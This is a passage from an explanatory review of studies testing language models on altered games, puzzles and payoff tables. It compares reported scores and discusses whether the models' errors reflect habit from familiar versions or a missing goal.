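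Accuracy also fell, on average, when the researchers added a wall that had no effect because the words WALL IS STOP were not lined up. They attribute this to the extra clutter. But the models may also have assumed that walls block the way, and one error that Cloos and colleagues list is claiming that a clear path is blocked. On the hardest levels, where the player had to break and make rules in new combinations, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20.0%, GPT-4o 17.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.7%.

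### When lava is safe

*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the conflict between habit and rule. Some of its levels contain rules such as LAVA IS SAFE and WALL IS YOU, which contradict what lava and walls normally do. *Semantic inertia* is the paper's term for a model's tendency to follow a word's usual meaning when the stated rule has changed it.

Their first experiment didn't ask models to solve anything. In 45 situations, the researchers compared two moves, one that follows from the stated rule and one that follows from habit, such as walking around the lava. They then read off the probability that each model gave to the two moves:

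ΔP = P(move that fits the rule) − P(move that fits the habit).

A negative value means the model leans towards the habit. Each model received the rules once in plain words and once in a form resembling code. The table lists averages for three model sizes in each family, from smallest to largest.

| Models | Rules in plain words | Rules as code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: 160 million, 1.4 billion, 12 billion | +0.16, +0.03, −0.11 | +0.02, +0.09, +0.18 |
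| Qwen3: 0.6 billion, 8 billion, 32 billion | +0.48, +0.17, +0.09 | +0.10, +0.16, +0.25 |
| Llama 3: 1 billion, 8 billion, 70 billion | −0.10, −0.16, −0.18 | +0.09, +0.22, +0.29 |

With plain words, the larger models in each family tended more towards habit, a pattern called inverse scaling. With code, the order reversed and the largest models did best. Co and Konuganti did not see inverse scaling in atomic chess when they raised the reasoning effort.

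The evidence is stronger for some families than for others. Xu and colleagues emphasize the Llama models, but the decline in that family is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.00 for the smallest model and from −0.30 to −0.07 for the largest. The published significance tests compare each average with zero, not with the averages for other sizes. In the Pythia and Qwen families, the intervals for the smallest and largest models don't overlap, but even the largest Qwen model leaned slightly towards the stated rule on average.

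A high score from a tiny model is also hard to interpret. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters can barely follow instructions, and it may lack the habit only because it has learned less about lava. The models had no chance to reason before the probabilities were read, so the experiment measures their first reaction.

Xu and colleagues believe that a rule is more closely linked to the everyday meanings of its words when it is written in plain language than when it is written in code. But their code prompts still contain words such as "Wall". A version with meaningless object names, like the tags in Alam's tic-tac-toe test, would show more directly how much the familiar words matter.

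### Solving the levels

In the second experiment, the models had to solve three kinds of whole levels: those whose rules match ordinary expectations, those whose rules contradict them, and those where the player has to change the rules along the way. The models either listed their moves directly or wrote a program to find a solution. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the percentage of levels solved by listing moves and the second is the percentage solved by writing a program.

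| Player | Usual rules | Contradictory rules | Rules that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9 / 13.3 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 / 62.2 | 6.7 / 53.3 | 2.2 / 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 / 68.9 | 13.3 / 31.1 | 8.0 / 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 / 71.1 | 13.3 / 31.1 | 10.0 / 28.0 |
| Specially trained Qwen2.5-7B with a planner | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

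Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, solved more than half of the ordinary levels by listing moves but only 6 of the 45 with contradictory rules. People also did worse on the contradictory levels, so those levels may be somewhat harder, but people's scores fell by only 13 percentage points, compared with 44 for Claude. Claude failed most of the contradictory levels despite using nearly three times as many reasoning tokens on them as on the ordinary ones.

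The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on every kind of level, and by a wide margin when it wrote programs, so these results do not show inverse scaling. The claim that bigger models do worse is based only on the next-move probabilities.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, scored about the same as Claude and Gemini when it listed its moves. It sometimes stated the right rule in its reasoning and then acted as if the old one applied. Similarly, the models in atomic chess played moves they had already refuted.

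Writing a program helped nearly every model, but it isn't clear that code is the reason. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules in several formats. On contradictory levels it solved 13.3% with plain language, 26.7% with PDDL, 31.1% with code and 40.0% with a simple table of rules. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from being able to run the rules as a program, but the table can't be run and still did better than code on these levels. Code did better where the rules changed during play, at 28.0% against 20.0%. The table and code differed by only four levels in each case, so the safest reading is that almost any orderly restatement of the rules helps.

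The comparison also has a column for the researchers' own method, which scores much higher. Its scores are identical to those of the specially trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the comparison is supposed to be about Gemini. That model also relied on a search program to find the moves, so its lead reflects the training and search as well as the use of code.

The training resembles Lin and colleagues' remedy. Xu and colleagues collected about 600 paired examples, in which the same board appeared once with a rule such as WALL IS STOP and once with its opposite, WALL IS PASS. For each example, the model had to write a program that simulated the game, and only the rule distinguished the two versions. With this paired training, the model and its planner solved 75.6% of the contradictory levels, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. They solved 72.4% in a separate test with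 rules absent from training, such as WATER IS PUSH.

A model that walks around safe lava is wrong about what lava does, but it may well be heading for the right flag. A level could test whether the model has the right goal by making WALL IS WIN the only winning rule and leaving a flag within easy reach. A model that could identify the wall as the winning object but walked to the flag anyway would be pursuing the game's usual goal instead of the one set by the level's rules.

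## Logic puzzles altered without becoming harder

The most common objection to all these tests is that an altered game may be harder than the original. The chess studies compared models with random play, which only partly answers this objection. Logic puzzles allow a better check because the player works alone towards a fixed answer, and a program can measure how much work reaching it takes.

In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) altered ten puzzle games and compared 5,250 new puzzles with 1,389 ordinary ones. They made some puzzles more complex, gave others an uncommon form or rule, and left 1,350 with no solution. They gave 21 models from 2025 four attempts at each puzzle and counted any answer over 32,768 tokens as wrong.

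### A Sudoku with letters and diagonals

One of their Sudoku variants replaces the digits with letters and requires both long diagonals to contain every letter once. Here is a small version, in which each row, column, two-by-two box and long diagonal must contain A, B, C and D:

```
A  B  C  D
C  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
```

The upper-left box lacks only D. With D in place, the diagonal from the upper left still needs B and C. The third column already has a C, so the diagonal continues with B and ends with C. The other cells follow in the same way, without any guessing:

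```
A  B  C  D
C  D  A  B
D  C  B  A
B  A  D  C
```

Using letters doesn't affect this reasoning, but the diagonal rule changes which grids count as solved. Without it, six grids fit the five given letters, and the setter would have to add at least two more letters to rule out the other five. A player that ignored the diagonals would have to guess, and would usually produce a valid ordinary Sudoku that repeats a letter on a diagonal. Counting such grids would show how often models fall back on the usual rules.

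Liang and colleagues designed their full-size puzzles in the same way, with several solutions under the ordinary rules and only one under the new ones. Such puzzles need more empty cells, and a standard solving program made more decisions and reached more contradictions on them. The diagonal Sudoku is therefore harder as well as less familiar, and can't be used to answer the objection.

### Results by type of change

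Liang and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from about 64% on the ordinary puzzles to about 35% on the altered ones, and that every model did worse. GPT-5 scored highest among the closed models and gpt-oss-120b among the open ones. Kimi-K2-Instruct had the largest drop, and MiniMax-M1 had the lowest scores.

To separate the effects of the changes, the researchers fitted this formula to the open models' results for each game:

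accuracy = *b* + *k*₁ · (larger search) + *k*₂ · (tighter constraints) + *k*₃ · (new form) + *k*₄ · (new rule).

Each bracket is 1 if the puzzle has that change and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the *k* values, in percentage points. A dash means the game had no such change.

| Game | The player's task | Larger search | Tighter constraints | New form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | Fill a grid with 0s and 1s | −74.1 | −2.5 | – | – |
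| Crypto | Decipher a text | −26.6 | – | – | – |
| Hanoi | Move disks between pegs | – | – | −22.5 | – |
| Hitori | Erase repeated numbers | −43.5 | – | −4.4 | – |
| Kakurasu | Mark cells to match given sums | −25.9 | −12.0 | −7.6 | – |
| Minesweeper | Locate mines from number clues | −25.5 | – | −0.1 | −29.6 |
| Navigation | Find the shortest route | – | −10.0 | – | −5.5 |
| Skyscraper | Work out building heights from what is visible | – | −2.0 | – | −3.7 |
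| Sudoku | Fill a grid without repeats | −39.1 | – | −23.1 | −14.0 |
| Zebralogic | Match people to attributes from clues | – | −33.6 | – | – |

Most of the largest drops come from larger searches, which would make a puzzle harder for any player, so these drops are weak evidence about recall.

The Sudoku estimates are rough. When the researchers used only puzzles with a single change, the effect of a new rule grew from −14.0 to −37.9. The "new form" column for Sudoku also combines letters, which had a minor effect, with irregular boxes, which were much harder for the models.

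### Changes that don't lengthen the search

Minesweeper offers the best test of the objection. A number on an open cell normally says how many of the eight cells around it contain mines. In the variant, it gives the number of *clusters*, or groups of mines that touch each other, including at the corners:

```
M  M  .
.  ?  .
.  .  M
```

The middle cell would normally show 3. In the variant it shows 2, because the two mines at the top form one cluster.

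This rule lowered the models' scores by 29.6 points, although the solving program needed fewer decisions than in the ordinary game. Replacing the numbers with letters lowered the scores by only 0.1 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that tracking clusters is beyond the models' "simple pattern-matching capabilities".

The drop could have two causes. In the ordinary game, once a player finds a mine next to a 1, all the other cells around that 1 are safe. In the variant they may not be, because another mine could touch the first. A model that cleared those cells out of habit would go wrong. The other possible cause is that counting clusters takes an extra step at every clue, which a count of the solver's decisions doesn't include.

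The altered Tower of Hanoi puzzles also take no more moves than the usual one. The player moves disks one at a time between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the variants, the disks start on random pegs, the target peg varies, and the labels may be out of order, so that disk 2 is smaller than disk 1. With three pegs and four disks, the usual start takes 15 moves, the most any start needs, and a random start takes 10 on average. Accuracy still fell by 22.5 points. However, a shorter solution can be harder to find, because a random start has to be worked out, while the usual solution follows a simple repeating pattern.

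In Hitori, Liang and colleagues increased the number of cells to erase without enlarging the grid, which didn't make the puzzles harder for a solver. On 5-by-5 grids, the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, was unaffected, scoring 81.5% before the change and 84.0% after. Qwen3-235B fell from 55.0% to 47.0% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 29.5% to 21.5%, probably because erasing more cells gave them more chances to make a mistake.

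### Where each measure of difficulty fails

*Search space* is the number of ways to fill in a puzzle before checking the rules. For Sudoku, Liang and colleagues calculate it as *M^N*, where *M* is the number of symbols and *N* the number of empty cells. The small puzzle above has 4^11, or about 4.2 million, possible fillings, yet it can be solved without guessing. Its difficulty depends on where the empty cells are and how much the given ones reveal.

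The size of the search space is also easy to miscalculate. For ordinary Minesweeper, the researchers multiply the number of ways to place mines around each clue, as if no two clues shared a cell. If two clues of 2 border the same four hidden cells, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 possibilities, though four cells allow only 16 arrangements. The researchers use a different formula, 2^*N*, for the cluster variant, so their finding that the variant has a slightly smaller search space is weak evidence that it is no harder, and the count of solver decisions is better evidence.

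Averages can also mislead. Across all the altered Minesweeper puzzles, the average search space is about 15 billion times larger than in the ordinary ones, but the median is smaller, at 8 million compared with 130 million for the ordinary puzzles.

*Solver steps* measure the work of finding a solution more directly, but they depend on the solver. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a simple solver that fills in every cell with only one possible value and every value with only one possible place, and guesses when it gets stuck. The puzzle's rating is the number of guesses. This is closer to how a person works, but it still leaves out the effort of reading the board and understanding the rules.

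The number of steps a solver takes can also be a misleading measure of difficulty for a model when a puzzle has several solutions. Hiding some clues in 6-by-6 Skyscraper puzzles made the solver take more steps, but gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 1.9% to 5.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model was guessing, and that more of its guesses were right because more answers were acceptable.

For changes of form, the measure used is *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text of a puzzle. Perplexity isn't an independent measure of difficulty, because it measures the unfamiliarity that the test is meant to study.

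Human solving times would include time spent reading and remembering as well as searching, but HardcoreLogic doesn't provide them. Habit might also slow an experienced Sudoku player on irregular boxes, just as it might slow a model. Beginners would be a better standard if researchers compared their times on the variant and the ordinary puzzle.

### Puzzles with no solution

Some puzzles in HardcoreLogic are unsolvable, either because a clue is contradictory or because a new rule blocks every solution. The prompts told the models how to answer in such cases. In one version of Hanoi, disks may move only to the right. The usual solution for three disks on three pegs begins by moving the smallest disk to the third peg, the middle disk to the second, and then the smallest back to the left. The new rule forbids that third move, and no other sequence works. A model that gave the usual seven moves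 would probably be reciting them from memory.

In Liang and colleagues' chart of the results, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 recognized unsolvable puzzles most often and MiniMax-M1 least often. Failures included running out of tokens and endless repetition as well as false solutions. When the stronger models failed, they had mostly reasoned their way to a wrong solution or run out of tokens. Weaker models more often gave a solution they had not derived or got stuck repeating themselves.

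Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may reach them without a valid reason. When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B called a puzzle unsolvable, they typically gave a valid reason, but MiniMax-M1 often said so only because it had failed to find a solution.

### Old strategies in the error analysis

For each of four models, Liang and colleagues also classified 50 wrong answers to solvable puzzles. One category, "misapplied", covers answers based on a correct understanding of the puzzle but an unsuitable method, often a more common one.

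| Model | Misapplied method | Misunderstood puzzle | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 12% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 22% | 58% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2% | 2% | 24% |

Misapplied methods and misunderstandings were more common on the altered puzzles than on the ordinary ones, but old strategies still account for only a small share of the errors. Three language models classified the errors, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. The models agreed only moderately, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

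These shares probably understate the effect of habit, because the sample includes puzzles that are only larger, where the old method is still correct. Habit can also appear as an invented fact, such as a false statement that a cell in the cluster game is safe.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Making a puzzle easier removes the objection. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

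In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which lowers every remainder by 1, with 0 becoming 2. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

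The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered yes without mentioning this simple pairing. It adapted the remainder argument instead, which shows only that this argument no longer rules the outcome out.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also retold the easy version in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

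| Model | Original (97) | Easy (97) | Original (64) | Easy (64) | Easy, retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in the retelling test scored 5 to 19 points higher when the easy puzzle no longer looked like the famous one. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording must have caused part of the failure, though it doesn't explain all of it. Retelling recovered 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o had lost on these puzzles, but only 9 of the 27 that o1 had lost.

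Four human judges checked the written solutions for assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original puzzle, and found them in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers, 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 and 63 of GPT-4o's 78. In 22 cases, o1 gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution. Old solutions are much more prominent here than in HardcoreLogic, probably because each unpuzzle is nearly identical to a text that the models had seen many times.

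A model might also treat a trivial version of a famous puzzle as a misprint and answer the original instead. That would be reasonable for some of these puzzles, but less so for the chameleon puzzle, where the new numbers make sense.

### The cost of suppressing a habit

An altered puzzle can be no harder to solve from scratch and still be harder for a player who has to suppress habits learned from the original. A test of recall is designed to detect this extra difficulty, but in a test of goals the difficulty is a confound, because a player who slips into an old habit may still be trying to reach the right result.

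Psychologists reason the same way about the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. Participants take longer to say "green" when the green letters spell "red". The colour is no harder to see, so psychologists attribute the delay to the habit of reading.

Extra work that even a newcomer would face, such as counting clusters, confounds both kinds of test. Researchers could measure its effect by training small networks from scratch on equal numbers of ordinary and altered puzzles. If the networks learned both equally well, a language model's extra errors on the altered puzzles would be more likely to come from habit. Malek and colleagues' retold puzzles are a simpler control, because they keep the logic and remove only the familiar wording.

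### Late 2026 models on an unfamiliar Sudoku

Late 2026 models appear to have no published scores on HardcoreLogic or the unpuzzles. The closest evidence comes from Davis and colleagues, who tested three such models in October 2026 on very hard ordinary Sudoku and on Snowflake Sudoku. A Snowflake puzzle is made of joined hexagons, each divided into six triangular cells. Each number from 1 to 6 must appear once in each hexagon and once around each point where three hexagons meet. Each model attempted 50 puzzles of each kind at high reasoning effort.

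| Model | Snowflake Sudoku | Very hard ordinary Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 44% |

For these models, the amount of search a puzzle required mattered far more than its unfamiliar shape. Claude used an average of 3,797 tokens on a Snowflake puzzle and 50,794 on an ordinary Sudoku, where 14 of its 23 failures came from reaching the token limit.

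Earlier models did much worse on unusual Sudoku. Seely (2025) found that, without help, the leading models of May 2025 solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, a collection of Sudoku variants. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles from an earlier Snowflake set. These scores of zero may partly reflect how much the models reasoned. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles without extended thinking and 27.3% with it.

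The Snowflake results show that current models can apply unfamiliar constraints, but not that they can avoid falling back on familiar ones. The prompt lists each group of cells whose values must all differ, so little in it would lead a model to apply ordinary Sudoku rules instead. By contrast, the cluster version of Minesweeper uses an ordinary-looking board but gives the numbers a new meaning.

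## Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors with changed payoffs

Each player picks one of two moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or one of three in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. An experimenter can change the goal by rewriting the payoffs while keeping the moves the same, and can calculate the best reply exactly. Unlike the chess network that played Horde, a language model can read the new payoffs in its prompt.

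In the most direct test of this kind, *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the payoffs and the names of the moves in Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors, separately and together. The instruction to get as many points as possible stayed the same, but the payoffs determine which outcomes are worth pursuing, so a model that ignores them is pursuing a different goal.

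### A dilemma without a dominant choice

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the model's points first, then the opponent's.

| Model's move | Opponent's move | Ordinary payoffs | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6, 1 | 4, 1 |
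| Defect | Defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With the ordinary payoffs, defecting in a single round earns 6 points instead of 4 if the opponent cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the opponent defects. Defecting is therefore the dominant choice, although two players who defect get only 2 points each, while two who cooperate get 4 each.

The changed payoffs are those of another classic game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperation, and defecting is still the best reply to defection. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the model can expect

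cooperate: 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q*

defect: 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*

so cooperating pays more whenever *q* is above one third. Georgousis and colleagues call mutual defection the "risk-dominant" outcome, meaning the safer one. Defecting does guarantee at least 2 points. But a player who gives the opponent even odds of cooperating expects 3.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so caution is a weak excuse for defecting with these numbers.

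### When one winning throw counts triple

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a tie earns nothing. The only mix of throws that no opponent can exploit is one third of each. In the changed version, paper's win over rock is worth 3 points and costs the loser 3. These are the points for the player whose throw is on the left:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
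|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Paper | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. In equilibrium, every throw must earn the opponent the same average, or the opponent would simply pick the best one. One player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, so that average is zero:

rock: −3*p* + *s* = 0

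paper: 3*r* − *s* = 0

scissors: −*r* + *p* = 0

So *r* = *p* and *s* = 3*r*. Since the three add up to 1, the new mix is one fifth rock, one fifth paper and three fifths scissors.

Giving paper extra points makes scissors more common, because paper becomes more tempting and scissors beats it. Georgousis and colleagues describe the right adjustment as a shift towards the throws with higher rewards, which is misleading here. A model that just threw more paper would be responding to the changed payoff but would still be easy to beat.

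A player relying on recall would keep playing each move a third of the time. An opponent could exploit this by always throwing paper, which would earn an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or two thirds of a point per round, and 16 points over the experiment's 24 rounds. But two players who both keep to equal thirds average zero against each other, and so do two who both use the new mix. An experimenter therefore can't tell recall from perfect play by a total near zero, and has to count how often each move was thrown. Georgousis and colleagues report that many models stayed close to equal thirds after the payoff change, which suggests recall.

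Even this isn't conclusive, because every throw is equally good against an opponent who uses the equilibrium mix. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, distinguish playing an equilibrium strategy from choosing well given one's beliefs about the other player. Asking each model to predict its opponent's next throw before choosing its own would apply that distinction here.

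### Opponents that change with the payoffs

The experiment tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and ran two of them both with and without extended thinking. The prompt included the payoffs but not the number of rounds, which was 16 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played against itself and against simple programs. One program played the single-round equilibrium, one repeated a fixed pattern, and others reacted to the model's earlier moves. Depending on the prompt, the model was told to answer immediately, reason step by step, or consider several perspectives. In some runs, the model answered several times and a majority vote decided the move.

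Besides points and cooperation, Georgousis and colleagues measured the round from which a model "understood" its opponent, but this measure only records good replies. With a step-by-step prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking counted as understanding the alternating opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma from round 1, before it had seen any moves. It defected every time, which is the best reply to any fixed pattern.

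The new payoffs also changed how one of the opponents played. In the ordinary dilemma, the equilibrium program always defects, so no model can earn more than 32 points against it. After the payoff change, the models averaged about 43. That fits a program that cooperates one third of the time, because every strategy earns an average of 8/3 points per round against it, or about 43 in total. By the study's measure, most models took until round 14 or later to understand this opponent, if they ever did. Georgousis and colleagues treat this as difficulty in recognizing a fixed strategy, but recognizing this one could not have raised a model's average score.

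The best possible score against the alternating opponent is 64 under both sets of payoffs, but it became harder to reach. Always defecting achieves it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in the Stag Hunt the model has to predict each move and match it. With immediate answers, the models scored between 52 and 63 points before the change and between 44 and 52 after it. That drop may be due as much to the need to predict as to the models still playing by the old payoffs.

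### Names and payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The headings of two sets of published results appear to have been swapped. In the set described as changing only the names, models that always cooperated with each other earned 96 points in 16 rounds, or 6 per round, but the ordinary payoffs give only 4. In the set described as changing both names and payoffs, the same models earned 64 points, or 4 per round, which fits the ordinary payoffs. The table below corrects for this and shows how often each model cooperated with itself when it answered immediately, averaged over opponents that used each of the three kinds of prompt. The new names were Stag for cooperating and Hare for defecting.

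| Model | Ordinary game | New names | New payoffs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 23% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0% | 10% | 67% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
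| Mistral Large | 83% | 60% | 77% | 97% |

The older Claude models and Llama already cooperated with themselves in every round of the ordinary game, so they could reach the perfect Stag Hunt score of 96 points without changing how they played. Georgousis and colleagues, however, regard these scores as evidence that the models adapted to the new incentives.

Claude Sonnet 4 provides better evidence. With thinking, it never cooperated under the ordinary payoffs but cooperated about two thirds of the time under the new ones, although the moves had the same names. Changing only the names made little difference. So the model was responding to the payoffs at least some of the time. Results varied widely between games, and judging by the figures, there were only about five games per pairing, so small differences in the table mean little.

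DeepSeek R1 kept defecting, and Georgousis and colleagues suggest that a model that does this is relying on the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma. That is plausible, but once both players have defected for a few rounds, defecting is the best reply in the Stag Hunt too. The first move of each game would be more informative than the average across rounds.

### Names and payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors

The name change in Rock-Paper-Scissors was harsher because it reversed every familiar result: rock beat paper, paper beat scissors and scissors beat rock. The game's structure stayed the same, so this was technically a disguise. The prompt stated which throw beat which. The table shows average points over 24 rounds against a program that repeated a fixed cycle, again with immediate answers.

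| Model | Ordinary game | Reversed names | New payoffs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.4 | −4.0 | −8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.6 | −12.4 | 35.0 | −13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 28.0 | −8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 34.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 30.6 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 13.8 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 15.2 | −16.2 |
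| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | 34.8 | −11.6 |
| *Best possible* | *24* | *24* | *40* | *40* |

On average, the models earned about 60% of the possible points both in the ordinary game and with the new payoffs. With reversed names, the average was negative under either set of payoffs. Against this opponent, name changes exposed more weaknesses than payoff changes, although Georgousis and colleagues conclude that payoff changes expose more.

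Mistral Large produced the clearest case. With immediate answers and majority voting, it won all 24 rounds of the ordinary game. When both names and payoffs changed, it scored −40, the lowest possible total, in every run. Always playing the throw that normally beats the opponent's next move in the cycle would produce exactly these two results. The model had apparently found the pattern but kept playing by the old rules. This looks like recall rather than a wrong goal, since a player told to score points would not lose every round on purpose.

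Step-by-step prompts helped some models use the stated rules. With reversed names, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from −12.4 to 18.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −2.6 to 15.8, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell to −9.0.

The good scores under the new payoffs are weak evidence of goal-directed play. A player who can predict the next throw should choose the throw that beats it, whether the win is worth 1 point or 3. The new payoffs affect the best choice only when the opponent's next throw is uncertain, and total scores are then a poor measure of play because good and bad mixes of throws can both average zero.

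Names can also influence play when they aren't reversed. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) kept the payoffs of Rock-Paper-Scissors but relabelled the moves, because earlier work had found that models favour certain familiar names and choose the number 1 more often than 2 or 3. Adding neutral names to the reversed-name test would help show how much of the drop comes from the old rules and how much from unfamiliar wording.

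### Cooperating on purpose

A model that cooperates when defecting would earn more may be following a social norm. Its makers may have trained it to be considerate, and people praise cooperation in much of its training text. If so, it is disregarding the instruction to maximize points but not repeating moves from memory.

The repeated games give little evidence that the models follow a norm of unconditional kindness. The Claude 3 models and Llama, which always cooperated with themselves in the ordinary dilemma, cooperated only about 10% to 20% of the time against the program that always defected. Cooperating with each other also earned them 64 points instead of 32. When nobody knows which round is the last, cooperating for as long as the other player does can earn the most points.

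A single round is a better test because there is no future cooperation to protect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas. This is evidence against a strong cooperative norm in those models, but it doesn't show that they calculated the payoffs, because defecting is also the textbook answer.

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, suggests how to separate these possibilities. It varied both the structure of a game and the story around it, such as a meeting between friends or diplomats. GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to the story but reasoned little about the structure, while GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 adjusted to both. In one of the games, Prisoner's Delight, cooperation is the dominant strategy. Cooperating earns 10 points rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather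 than 2 if the other player defects.

In single rounds, a player that maximizes points would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate in Prisoner's Delight. A player that follows a norm of cooperating would cooperate in both, and one that recalled the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma would defect in both. The Stag Hunt distinguishes these players less well, because the best move depends on what a player expects the other to do.

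Comprehension questions would help rule out the possibility that a model misread the payoff table. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, included such questions for Llama 2. Georgousis and colleagues used no measure that checks whether the model understood the payoffs.

Another useful control is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best reply unchanged. *More at Stake* (2026) did this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the models' strategies changed with the size of the stakes. A player interested only in points would have no reason to change strategy, so something besides the best reply must have influenced the models.

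A model might also defect because it is trying to beat its opponent instead of collecting points. The prompt that Georgousis and colleagues used could encourage this, since it describes a game "against" other players. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 points and the cooperator gets 1, whereas both get 6 if they cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns a player fewer points but puts it ahead. DeepSeek R1's persistent defection fits this competitive goal as well as it fits recall.

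Prisoner's Delight has the same ambiguity. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 3. Swapping those two numbers would make cooperation the better choice both for collecting points and for getting ahead. Defecting would then serve neither goal, so if a model still defected, habit from the ordinary dilemma would be a much more likely explanation.

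## How to tell a missing goal from a missing skill

When a model plays a variant badly, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may lack the skill to reach the right one. To tell which, an experimenter needs to estimate how well the same model would have played if it had used all its skill to pursue the stated goal. A score far below that estimate suggests that the model was pursuing the wrong goal, while a low score close to it suggests that the model lacked skill.

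### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure on this idea. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

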